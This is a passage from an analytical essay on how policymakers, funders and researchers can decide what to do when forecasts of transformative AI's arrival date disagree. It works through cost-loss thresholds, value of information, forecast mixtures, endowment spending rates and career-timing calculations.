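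Each method has weaknesses. Expected value depends on the probabilities the legislator doesn't trust, and a tiny probability can decide the result if the stakes are large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is a reason to believe in God. Someone who counts every life that might ever exist could use the same reasoning to put the smallest risk of extinction above every other concern.

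Minimising regret ignores how likely each date is, so the choice depends heavily on which dates the legislator lists. The rule selects strict licensing if she leaves out arrival after 2036, and waiting if she leaves out arrival by the end of 2028. Deciding which dates are plausible enough to include requires a judgement about probability, so the rule still depends on uncertain probabilities.

The choice can also change when someone proposes a policy that the rule rejects. Suppose the new option is to halt all AI development, which would score 90 if AI arrived by the end of 2028, −40 in the middle period and −80 after 2036. Its greatest regret is 110, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best available score for early arrival from 60 to 90, which increases the greatest regret from building capacity to 70. The rule now selects strict licensing, whose greatest regret is still 60, although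 none of the original scores has changed.

The result of robust decision making depends on what score counts as tolerable. If a policy must score at least 10 on every date, only building capacity qualifies, and if the minimum is 15, no policy does. A legislator who uses a range of probabilities has to choose where the range ends, and if the range is very wide, the choice of policy can depend entirely on the worst case.

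All the methods also need scores for the policies, and people dispute these as much as the dates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we often don't know whether a policy would do good or harm, let alone how much. They think restricting access to powerful models makes society more vulnerable, because it then depends on a few companies and on restrictions that may fail. A legislator who agrees with them would give strict licensing a lower score even if AI arrives early, and rules for handling uncertain dates can't determine whether she is right.

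### Policies that help on any date

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all want governments to build up technical expertise, require AI developers to disclose their safety measures, and watch for any company secretly using AI to make very rapid progress. They also support independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and they oppose giving current AI systems control of critical infrastructure.

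They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The agreement on the earlier forecast has probably not lasted, but the policies the group agreed on never depended on it.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a fuller case for something like the middle row of the table. They want governments to build strong institutions with flexible legal powers and access to information from AI companies before deciding how much to regulate. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the risks are obvious may run out of time. They say this would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies, which seems optimistic given that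 their list includes mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Their proposal assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years. This is a much weaker forecast than a median date, but someone who rejected it would have less reason to spend the money.

Agreement has led to little action. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US federal government had done nothing concrete about transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers. They blame slow and fragmented government, which they think partly explains the appeal of emergency powers.

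Agreement ends at policies that would help on one timeline and do harm on another. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends openly released models and more competition between developers, which they think would make society more resilient. They admit that the same measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but advise governments to pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. By their own standard of robustness, this is a gamble that succeeds if AI develops as slowly as they expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts instead that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do.

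Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work here, and they are probably right about open models. Once a company has published a model, nobody can recall every copy. A legislator who allows publication can tighten the rules for later models, but she has already acted on the assumption that the published one is safe.

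## Finding out whether a decision depends on the date

Whether to let companies publish their most powerful models depends on when transformative AI will arrive, but many other decisions would be the same for any plausible date. A short calculation can often show whether a decision depends on the date, and it is worth doing before arguing about forecasts.

### The cost threshold

Suppose that preparing for AI costs C and avoids a loss L if AI arrives before a given year. Someone who prepares pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't prepare loses L if AI arrives before that year and nothing otherwise, an average of p × L, where p is the probability of arrival by then. Preparing is therefore cheaper when:

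p > C ÷ L

Meteorologists have used this rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost-to-loss ratios from several studies, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A council with the road-gritting ratio should send out its lorries whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 90%, the council doesn't need to know who is right, because both figures are above the threshold.

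To apply this to AI, suppose a benefits agency expects a flood of claims if AI takes over most office work by the end of 2030. It could write a contingency plan for $2 million or build a new claims system for $30 million. Each would avoid a separate $100 million loss. One forecaster puts the chance of AI taking over that work by then at 10%. Another puts it at 40%, close to the 42% in the invented forecast from the first section.

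| Measure | Cost | Threshold | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | $2 million | 2% | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| New claims system | $30 million | 30% | Not worth doing | Worth doing |

The agency should write the plan whichever forecaster it believes. The forecasters' disagreement matters only for the decision about the claims system, where even a modest revision to the forecast could change the answer. For example, moving every date in the invented forecast two years later would lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 from 42% to 22%.

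The costs and losses should be estimated as carefully as the probability. C should include any harm the measure does if AI comes late, minus any benefit it brings regardless of when AI comes. If the contingency plan would also save the agency $2 million in an ordinary recession, and a recession is certain to come, the plan is worth writing even for someone who thinks AI will never arrive. L should include only the damage that the measure would prevent. If the claims system prevented only half of the $100 million loss, its threshold would rise to 60%, and neither forecast would justify building it.

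The rule also minimises average losses, which suits a council that grits its roads every winter better than a society that faces the arrival of transformative AI once. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated a month of warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of safe days, while extreme losses were lowest at 23%. Someone who couldn't survive the loss should therefore prepare at a lower probability than C ÷ L.

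### What better information is worth

If a decision does depend on the date, the next step is to ask how much it would help to know more. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the value of information as the expected benefit of learning something that reduces the chance of a wrong decision. For the agency:

value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of choosing after learning the answer

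Suppose the agency finds the two forecasters equally credible, so its own probability is 25%. The table shows its expected cost, in millions of dollars, if it chooses now and if it learns something first.

| What the agency knows when it chooses | Contingency plan | New claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than now | 2 | 25 |
| Which forecaster is right | 2 | 20 |
| Whether AI will arrive by the end of 2030 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

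At a 25% chance, the agency wouldn't build the claims system and would expect to lose $25 million (25% of $100 million). If it knew in advance whether AI would arrive in time, it would build the system only when needed, at an expected cost of $7.5 million (25% of $30 million). That information is worth the difference, $17.5 million, which is the most the agency should pay for any research on the question. Learning only which forecaster is right would be worth $5 million, because AI might still arrive if the chance is 10% and might not if it is 40%.

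Learning which forecaster is right is worth nothing for the contingency plan, because the agency would write the plan either way. Knowing the arrival period would still save $1.5 million on average, because the agency could skip the plan if AI was coming later. That saving falls to zero if the plan pays for itself in a recession.

Nobody can tell the agency the arrival date, but a study might change its probability estimate a little. The study is useful only if it could move the estimate across the threshold before the agency has to choose. A survey that could move the estimate from 25% only as far as 22% or 28% would not help the agency decide about the claims system, however well designed it was.

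### Whether timeline research earns its attention

After about a decade in AI policy, including four years at OpenAI, Miles Brundage came to doubt that better timelines would help him much. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), he argued that the most useful thing such research could do was show that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that it had already done so. He thought people who still weren't persuaded were unlikely to change their minds after a few more surveys.

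He also thought most of the necessary work was urgent under any timeline. His list included better risk assessment, safety coordination between AI companies, getting competent people into government, and starting on regulation. Even accurate forecasts had been of limited use to him. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but they still had to study each system's risks once it existed and alert people who had ignored the forecasts.

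The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, objects to how people use timelines, arguing that a plan that changes with every new model was too fragile to begin with. Some people drop a promising project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median forecast as a deadline, although half the probability lies after it.

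This is good advice about medians, but it doesn't show that a pause is the right policy on every date. In the invented scores for the legislator's options, a pause did the most good on early dates and the most harm on late ones. Someone who prefers a pause has usually already decided that the danger is close.

Another argument concerns alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One researcher estimated that turning the best current idea into something tested and deployed would take about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should build up their basic understanding, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For recruitment, the cutoff is about five years, because a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

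Others replied that the date also affects which systems researchers should study. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, and techniques for examining those models will still apply. If it takes decades, someone may have invented a different design by then. The researcher agreed that this matters but thought people should study the likely design directly instead of inferring it from a date.

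Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave Brundage the strongest counterexamples in comments on the essay. Some projects are so expensive that they could absorb nearly all the money available to the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers who try to do the most good they can. The cost-benefit calculation for these projects depends directly on the probability of AGI within a given period, so if that probability doubles, it is worth paying twice as much for the same result. His examples were funding a preferred AI company, investing in chip production and spending on US politics, and he said the first two could each absorb tens of billions of dollars a year.

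The date also affects projects unrelated to AI. Another comment in the exchange gave the example of a technology that needs 30 years to have an effect. If AGI would make the technology redundant and the median date for AGI is 20 years away, the technology is less than half as important as it would otherwise be.

Brundage accepted that funding a company was more sensitive to timelines than the policies he had listed, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay. But he thought such funding might make sense on longer timelines too, because the company could influence norms and public attitudes.

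Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk, argued that a difference of more than a couple of years in when AGI arrives often changes what to do. If it arrived before 2030, he expected one of fewer than 15 existing companies to build it, so he favoured working with those companies directly. If it arrived later, he expected more companies and some governments to have joined the race, which would make it more useful to work with governments and to build a safety community in China.

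Much of this disagreement comes from the range of dates people had in mind. Brundage granted that timelines of one year and a hundred years would call for different actions. In 2022 he could treat such a wide gap as an extreme case, but serious forecasts now range from 2027 to after 2050. An alignment researcher who uses the 18-month rule therefore has to decide whether to believe the earliest forecasts.

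More timeline research would not necessarily settle the matter. Brundage said he would change his mind if he saw several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline work, beyond just taking AGI seriously. METR's assessment of Anthropic clearly changed forecasts this autumn, but by Brundage's standard that is useful only if someone then acts differently.

### Which decisions are sensitive

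The case for basic safety measures depends least on the date. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities and protects them from theft reduces risks that exist today. It also gains experience that will help with later systems, as Brundage points out. The choice between types of safety work depends more on the date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027.

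Drafting a law also takes little enough effort to be worthwhile on most forecasts. Bringing it into force depends more on the forecast, because the restrictions burden people immediately. Brundage cites a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy: governments that act early know too little about a technology, but the technology becomes harder to change if they wait. A legislator can reduce the problem by having a bill ready and agreeing on a trigger, an observable event that would lead her to introduce it.

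**Founding an institution** takes longer. Suppose a new regulator needs four years to hire staff and learn its job. If the government founds it at the end of 2026, the invented forecast gives a 58% chance that it will be ready before the milestone. Waiting one year lowers that to 51%, and waiting two lowers it to 45%. For someone who expects AI around 2050, the same delay would barely change the chance. The date therefore matters more for how urgent it is to found the regulator than for whether to have one. It may also affect how choosy a funder can be. Campos suggests that it is probably worth waiting a couple of years for ideal founders if AGI will come after 2030, but that a funder who expects it sooner should consider backing people who are merely good.

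**Training people** is more sensitive to the date, because training may have little value until it is finished. Forethought thinks that outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI research is automated by 2027 than if it takes until 2035 or 2045. The same goes for supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach more influential positions. But a late date is not a reason to delay training. Ord (2014) explains in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that training and recruitment should come early because they increase the amount of work people can do later, while work on a specific danger often goes better once the danger is close enough to see clearly.

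**Building infrastructure** can be extremely sensitive to the date, since the builder commits the money before knowing how much demand there will be. Data centres take one to two years to build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an interview with Patel why he doesn't buy as much computing power as his own expectations might justify. According to Fortune (2026), he said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, a company whose forecast is one year too early has only a tenth of the income it planned on.

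Amodei therefore accepts that Anthropic may be unable to serve every customer. In his case, preparing for fast progress could itself cause the ruinous loss, so he needs to be more confident than C ÷ L implies before he buys.

### How fast to spend an endowment

A charitable fund that wants AI to go well has to decide how much to spend each year and how much to invest. Money still unspent when AGI arrives may be useless, but a fund that spends everything early has nothing left if AGI comes late.

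*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings, which earn a return. Research and influence accumulate but lose value over time, and each extra dollar spent on them in a year buys less than the one before. With the paper's inputs, influence halves in a little under three years if nobody maintains it.

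The chance that AGI goes well depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up by the time it arrives. It follows an S-shaped curve, so early preparations achieve little, further work helps a great deal, and eventually extra effort adds little again. The model then looks for the spending schedule that maximises:

sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well, given the preparations made by then)

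Later years count for slightly less because other catastrophes might happen first. The table gives the approximate share of the fund to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(The authors give slightly different figures for the two lowest rates elsewhere in the same essay.)

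The date matters most when the problem is hard. With little time, the funder has to spend heavily to reach the steep part of the curve at all, whereas with more time it can let the money grow and reach that part later.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, less than the model's recommended rate in any of the nine cases. On their figures, a funder spending at that rate should spend more whatever the date, and needs a forecast only to decide how much more. If the median was 2030, the best schedule for a problem of medium difficulty gave a chance of success 39% higher, in relative terms, than spending a steady 4% a year. If the median was 2050, the improvement was only 12%.

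An earlier model, in Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also found that short timelines favour faster spending, but its optimal rate never exceeded 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. The later model's highest rate is seven times that. Dickens warned that his model was wrong, though it might still be right in the ways that matter.

Cook and Corlouer's rates also rest on some weak inputs. Their model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook says he spent only five minutes on some of them. They assumed the fund was growing by 20% a year, based on how the effective altruism movement's money had grown since 2015. More than half of the movement's estimated $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, though in their tests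 the rate stayed above what funders were spending. The model also leaves out most research paid for by people outside the fund. Cook and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines.

In one result from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending comes after the most likely year for AGI. A commenter wondered whether this was a reductio of the whole model. But a milestone can have a good chance of arriving after its most likely year, and in the invented forecast that chance is 78%. Waiting a little longer can therefore make sense if the fund is growing faster than the yearly probability of AGI is falling.

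A funder who spends at the wrong rate can do lasting damage. Suppose two funds of $100 million each earn 8.5% a year. One spends 30% of its balance at the start of each year because it expects AGI around 2030, and the other spends 10% because it expects AGI around 2050. After four years, the faster spender has about $33 million left and the slower one has $91 million. If AGI is still twenty years away at that point, the faster spender will have to do most of its work with a third of its money. The slower spender will have left most of its money unspent if AGI arrives in the fourth year.

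## Weighing a choice across all the possible dates

Each of those funds planned around a single median date. A funder who finds both forecasts credible has to combine them into one set of probabilities, then work out how much good her money would do if AI arrived at each date.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years. In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median estimate for when all remote work would be automated was 2045. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to believe that equally informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to be right. Ord finds this unreasonable because,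 when two equally informed people disagree, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time.

He adds that the forecasters are themselves unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He still gave 2038 in July, in Wiblin's (2026) interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months.

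How much this argument should change someone's view depends on whom they consider equally informed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years. The commenter agreed that distributions should be wide but said that deferring to other experts barely changed those odds. The commenter also prefers to publish numbers from before any deference, so that forecasters don't copy each other. This helps anyone combining forecasts, because averaging forecasts that have already moved towards the same experts counts those experts twice.

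The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average their probabilities for each year, which gives a mixture:

chance by a given year = w × A's chance + (1 − w) × B's chance

Here w is the weight on forecaster A. Both forecasts have to concern roughly the same event. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay and the LEAP panel's AGI forecast are fairly close, since both describe AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all cognitive work. Kokotajlo gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after. The answers that the panel's experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute imply about a 20% chance by 2039, which the table spreads evenly from 2027.

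| Arrival | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 28% | 3% | 16% |
| By the end of 2032 | 63% | 9% | 36% |
| By the end of 2036 | 76% | 15% | 46% |
| Later or never | 24% | 85% | 54% |

The mixture's median is about 2040, close to Ord's. Averaging the two medians instead would give about 2044 and leave out the figure the legislator needs, the 16% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

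A mixture of forecasts is usually wider than the individual forecasts in it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A funder who consulted one typical expert would therefore get a range about 30% too narrow, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 30%.

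Changing the weights does not always change the decision. With three quarters of the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 22%, and with one quarter it is 9%. A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking in both cases, but one that costs 15% is worth taking only in the first.

### Forecasters who ignore the news

If two forecasts are always averaged with equal weights, a forecaster who repeats the same late date every year, whatever happens, keeps half the weight forever. The standard correction is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave to what actually happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. For example, if one forecaster gave 15% to a result that occurred and the other gave it 5%, equal weights become 75% and 25%.

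Recent results favour forecasters who gave earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

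Forecasters were more surprised by progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 60%, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

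It is less clear that the slow forecasters are ignoring evidence. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, 74% of the returning participants were within one point of their old answer on a ten-level scale. But one point can separate an impact like electricity's from one like agriculture's, so some of those participants could have changed their minds considerably. High test scores also don't refute people who doubt that benchmarks are very informative about the milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this disagreement.

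The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on only some of these doubts. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Ord's case for late dates rests largely on things that are harder to test. He told Wiblin that recent leaps came mostly in fields where a computer can check an answer and the AI can try again, whereas an AI learning to run a café at a profit might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. He also thinks even a superintelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate and need six months to 20 years to gain the experience that senior jobs require.

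### What November changes

The November forecasts move the mixture earlier without making it much narrower. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to the one in Kokotajlo's March distribution. Replacing his old figure with 50% and keeping the panel's figure gives the mixture a probability of about 26% by the end of 2027. The mixture's 90th percentile is still beyond 2100, because the panel gives a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never, and half of that, 10%, goes into the mixture.

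The panel answered in the spring, and its members would probably give earlier dates today. Their forecasts may also deserve less weight. But the acceleration that METR estimated also surprised the fast forecasters, whose model gave it a probability of less than 4%. If the slow forecasters would have given it 1%, equal weights would shift to 80% for the fast forecasters and 20% for the slow ones. If the true acceleration was nearer the bottom of METR's range, the slow forecasters could have expected it almost as readily as the fast ones, and the weights should hardly change.

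There are other reasons not to discard the late dates. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Lorica notes that many of the tasks behind the estimate have clear answers, so the findings may not apply to messier work. Opinion had also swung sharply earlier in the year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video explaining why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but they were already shortening again when he published it. A funder who had dropped the early dates that winter would have regretted it within months.

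The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If the funder thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push arrival past 2027, a 50% forecast of arrival by then falls to 35%. She should therefore shift a good deal of probability to the next two years and keep planning for the 2040s.

### When the important decisions fall

Even a full distribution of arrival dates can mislead people if they assume their work stops mattering when AI arrives. Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?* suggests planning around the dates when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. People have probably made some of these decisions already. They will make others around the time AI first becomes able to threaten humanity and, if all goes well, still others later, when they decide what to do with AI's abilities.

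The two kinds of date can be far apart, as Ryan Greenblatt's estimates show. He gives roughly even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. But he assigns only 15% of the importance of decisions to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029 to 2032, and 20% to 2033 to 2036, leaving 40% for later years.

Coefficient Giving applies this to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree. She would do nothing useful while studying, but the degree would make her 40% more effective in each year of work afterwards, until the end of 2036, when the rest of her career would count for more.

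If she plans around a median arrival date at the end of 2033, she can work seven years without the degree or five with it. The choice is a tie, since 7 × 1 and 5 × 1.4 both equal 7. Coefficient Giving used a spread of arrival dates around a similar median and found the degree slightly better. The degree is slightly worse on the invented forecast from the first section, whose median is a year earlier, because she would give up about 1.7 expected years of work before AI arrives and gain the equivalent of about 1.5.

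With Greenblatt's figures for importance, she loses the 15 points that fall before 2029 if she studies, and gains 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which is 18. The degree is now better by three points.

### How much her work matters in each period

Leverage is how much difference a given effort makes if AI arrives at a given time. Coefficient Giving credits Greenblatt with two reasons to think leverage is higher if AI arrives early. Few people are working on the problem now, and many more, including world leaders, will probably join them if there is time. Work is also easier to target if AI arrives early, because we can make a good guess at which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved.

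The foundation's example uses a leverage of 3x before 2029, 1x from 2029 to 2036 and a third after that.

| Period | Importance | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

Studying now loses her 45 points and still gains her only 18, so she should take the job. The two options tie at a leverage of 1.2, because 15 × 1.2 = 18. The job is better if her work before 2029 is worth at least a quarter more than the same work later.

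Which choice is better depends more on this multiplier than on the date. At 3x, the degree would become the better choice only if the share of importance before 2029 fell from 15% to less than 7%, with the other periods staying in the same proportion to each other. But the multiplier is the least reliable number in the calculation. Coefficient Giving took it from staff answers in 2024 to a slightly different question, and warns that it may be totally wrong.

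The calculation may also misapply the 3x multiplier. The arguments for it concern worlds where AI arrives before 2029, but the calculation applies it to years before 2029. If AI research became fully automated in late 2028, governments would still face many urgent decisions in 2029 and 2030, and the graduate could help with them. Some of the extra leverage would then fall in the years after her degree, so studying would look better than it does in the table.

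Anyone can adapt the sum to another course of study by asking how much the training must raise her yearly impact to be worthwhile:

required increase = weighted importance while training ÷ weighted importance while the training still helps

For the master's degree, this is 15 ÷ 45 (33%) without leverage and 45 ÷ 45 (100%) with it. The next table adds a doctorate from 2027 to the end of 2031. It assumes that importance is spread evenly within each period and that a student contributes nothing. The second assumption undervalues a doctorate in AI safety.

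| Training | How long it helps | No leverage | Coefficient Giving's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year master's | Until 2036 | 33% | 100% |
| Two-year master's | Whole career | 18% | 77% |
| Five-year doctorate | Until 2036 | 129% | 243% |
| Five-year doctorate | Whole career | 51% | 161% |

A doctorate that doubles someone's effectiveness for the rest of her career is worthwhile only if the calculation leaves out leverage. Doubling is plausible for someone who needs the qualification to do research at all, so her decision depends on whether the leverage figures apply to her.

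### Leverage depends on the work

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives reasons to think that they may not. MacAskill and Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They start with work to prevent AI from taking over:

value of the work = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

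People who argue for concentrating on early dates usually consider only the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor also estimated how good the future would be if humans kept control. Taylor guessed it would be 29% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill guessed 54%. Their main reason is that a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Both think the future would be worse in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one, largely because China would have more influence. So a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that one.

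MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. They think funders probably don't, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so funders should focus on dates nearer 2035. People trying to improve a future in which humans keep control should focus on even later dates, because their work is wasted if AI takes over, and MacAskill and Taylor expect society to be better at preventing a takeover if it has more time.

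These estimates are fragile. For the 2027 scenario, Taylor gave a 57% chance that enough people with good values would hold power, conditional on avoiding various disasters, and MacAskill gave 16%. They say they might easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. But their distinction between kinds of work doesn't depend on exact numbers, and it weakens the case against the master's degree. Experienced people's work matters most on early dates, and someone in her first policy job has little experience, so a 3x multiplier is probably too high for her.

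### Reasons to favour early or late dates

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney collects further arguments on both sides. In favour of acting on early dates, he says that switching from short-range plans to long-range ones is easier than the reverse, because if AI turns out to be further off, there will be time to make a new plan. He acknowledges that this doesn't hold for everything, since nobody can build a movement in a hurry at the end.

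On the other side, many people who work on AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have much more influence in ten years. Some projects, such as an international agreement, may need many steps that have to happen in order. Delaney also thinks a later US government might be more willing to regulate AI than the Trump administration. And the best possible futures, which may matter most, might need a society that has had time to prepare.

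Whether someone should focus on early or late AI arrival can depend on how dangerous she thinks each would be. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. If early arrival carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and late arrival 2%, about four fifths of the total risk comes from early arrival, and someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate there. If the risks are 99% and 80%, nearly all the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from late arrival, and she may do more good by preparing for that. In both cases, she still has to ask where extra effort could change the outcome, since it can do little where safety or catastrophe is already almost certain.

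Delaney finds the reasons for early dates slightly stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution. In the invented forecast, that is 2029, three years before the median. The rule is convenient for someone who won't do the full calculation, but it relies on a single date, which Ord warned against. Delaney admits that weighing every date would be better in theory.

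### Projects that take years

Ord uses the example of a book to show that a slow project can still be worthwhile when the arrival date of transformative AI is very uncertain. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan, write, publish and read it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once decided against writing another book because he thought AI was too close, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

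The discount depends on the forecast. Under the invented forecast, AI has a 49% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, so the book would keep only about half its value. To be the better choice, it would have to be roughly twice as good as a quick alternative, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's forecast. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose half its value, but said that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good.

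Slow projects face a harder test when early work has more leverage. If work that takes effect now does three times as much as work that takes effect later, Ord's book would have to be 3.75 times as good as the quick alternative (3 ÷ 0.8). He recognises that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

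He supports this with projects that worked. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how much a slow project can achieve when it has time, but they all come from years in which transformative AI didn't arrive, so they aren't evidence of how likely the next project is to get that time.

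Ord also warns against choosing a project to avoid feeling foolish later. Someone who spends four years on a book and sees AI make it irrelevant will regret it, but she may still have made the right choice given what she knew. Minimising regret is easier to defend for a legislator whose mistake could harm a whole country than for one of thousands of people each trying a different project.

### Why a community should spread its work and a person shouldn't

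Ord returns to the mayor with a volcano beside his town. If it might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there isn't time to build anything. If the eruption might be ten years away, the town should also build earthworks to divert the lava. Each date seems plausible to some experts, so the mayor should do both. Similarly, Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

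A group gains from spreading its work because the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. Suppose a hundred people have to divide themselves between preparing for early and late arrival, and the good each team does grows with the square root of its size. Early arrival has a 30% chance and 3x leverage. The total is:

value = 0.3 × 3 × √(people on early dates) + 0.7 × √(people on late dates)

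If all 100 people work on early dates, the value is 9. The best split, with 62 people on early dates and 38 on late ones, gives 11.4. Even if all 100 agreed exactly about the probabilities, they could still do best by working on different dates.

The group would do much worse if each person split her own week 62 to 38. Someone who divides her time between a government office and a doctorate will probably do neither properly. At the best split, one more person would add the same amount to either team, so a newcomer should choose the work that suits her. Delaney thinks people already at AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates and school pupils on later ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

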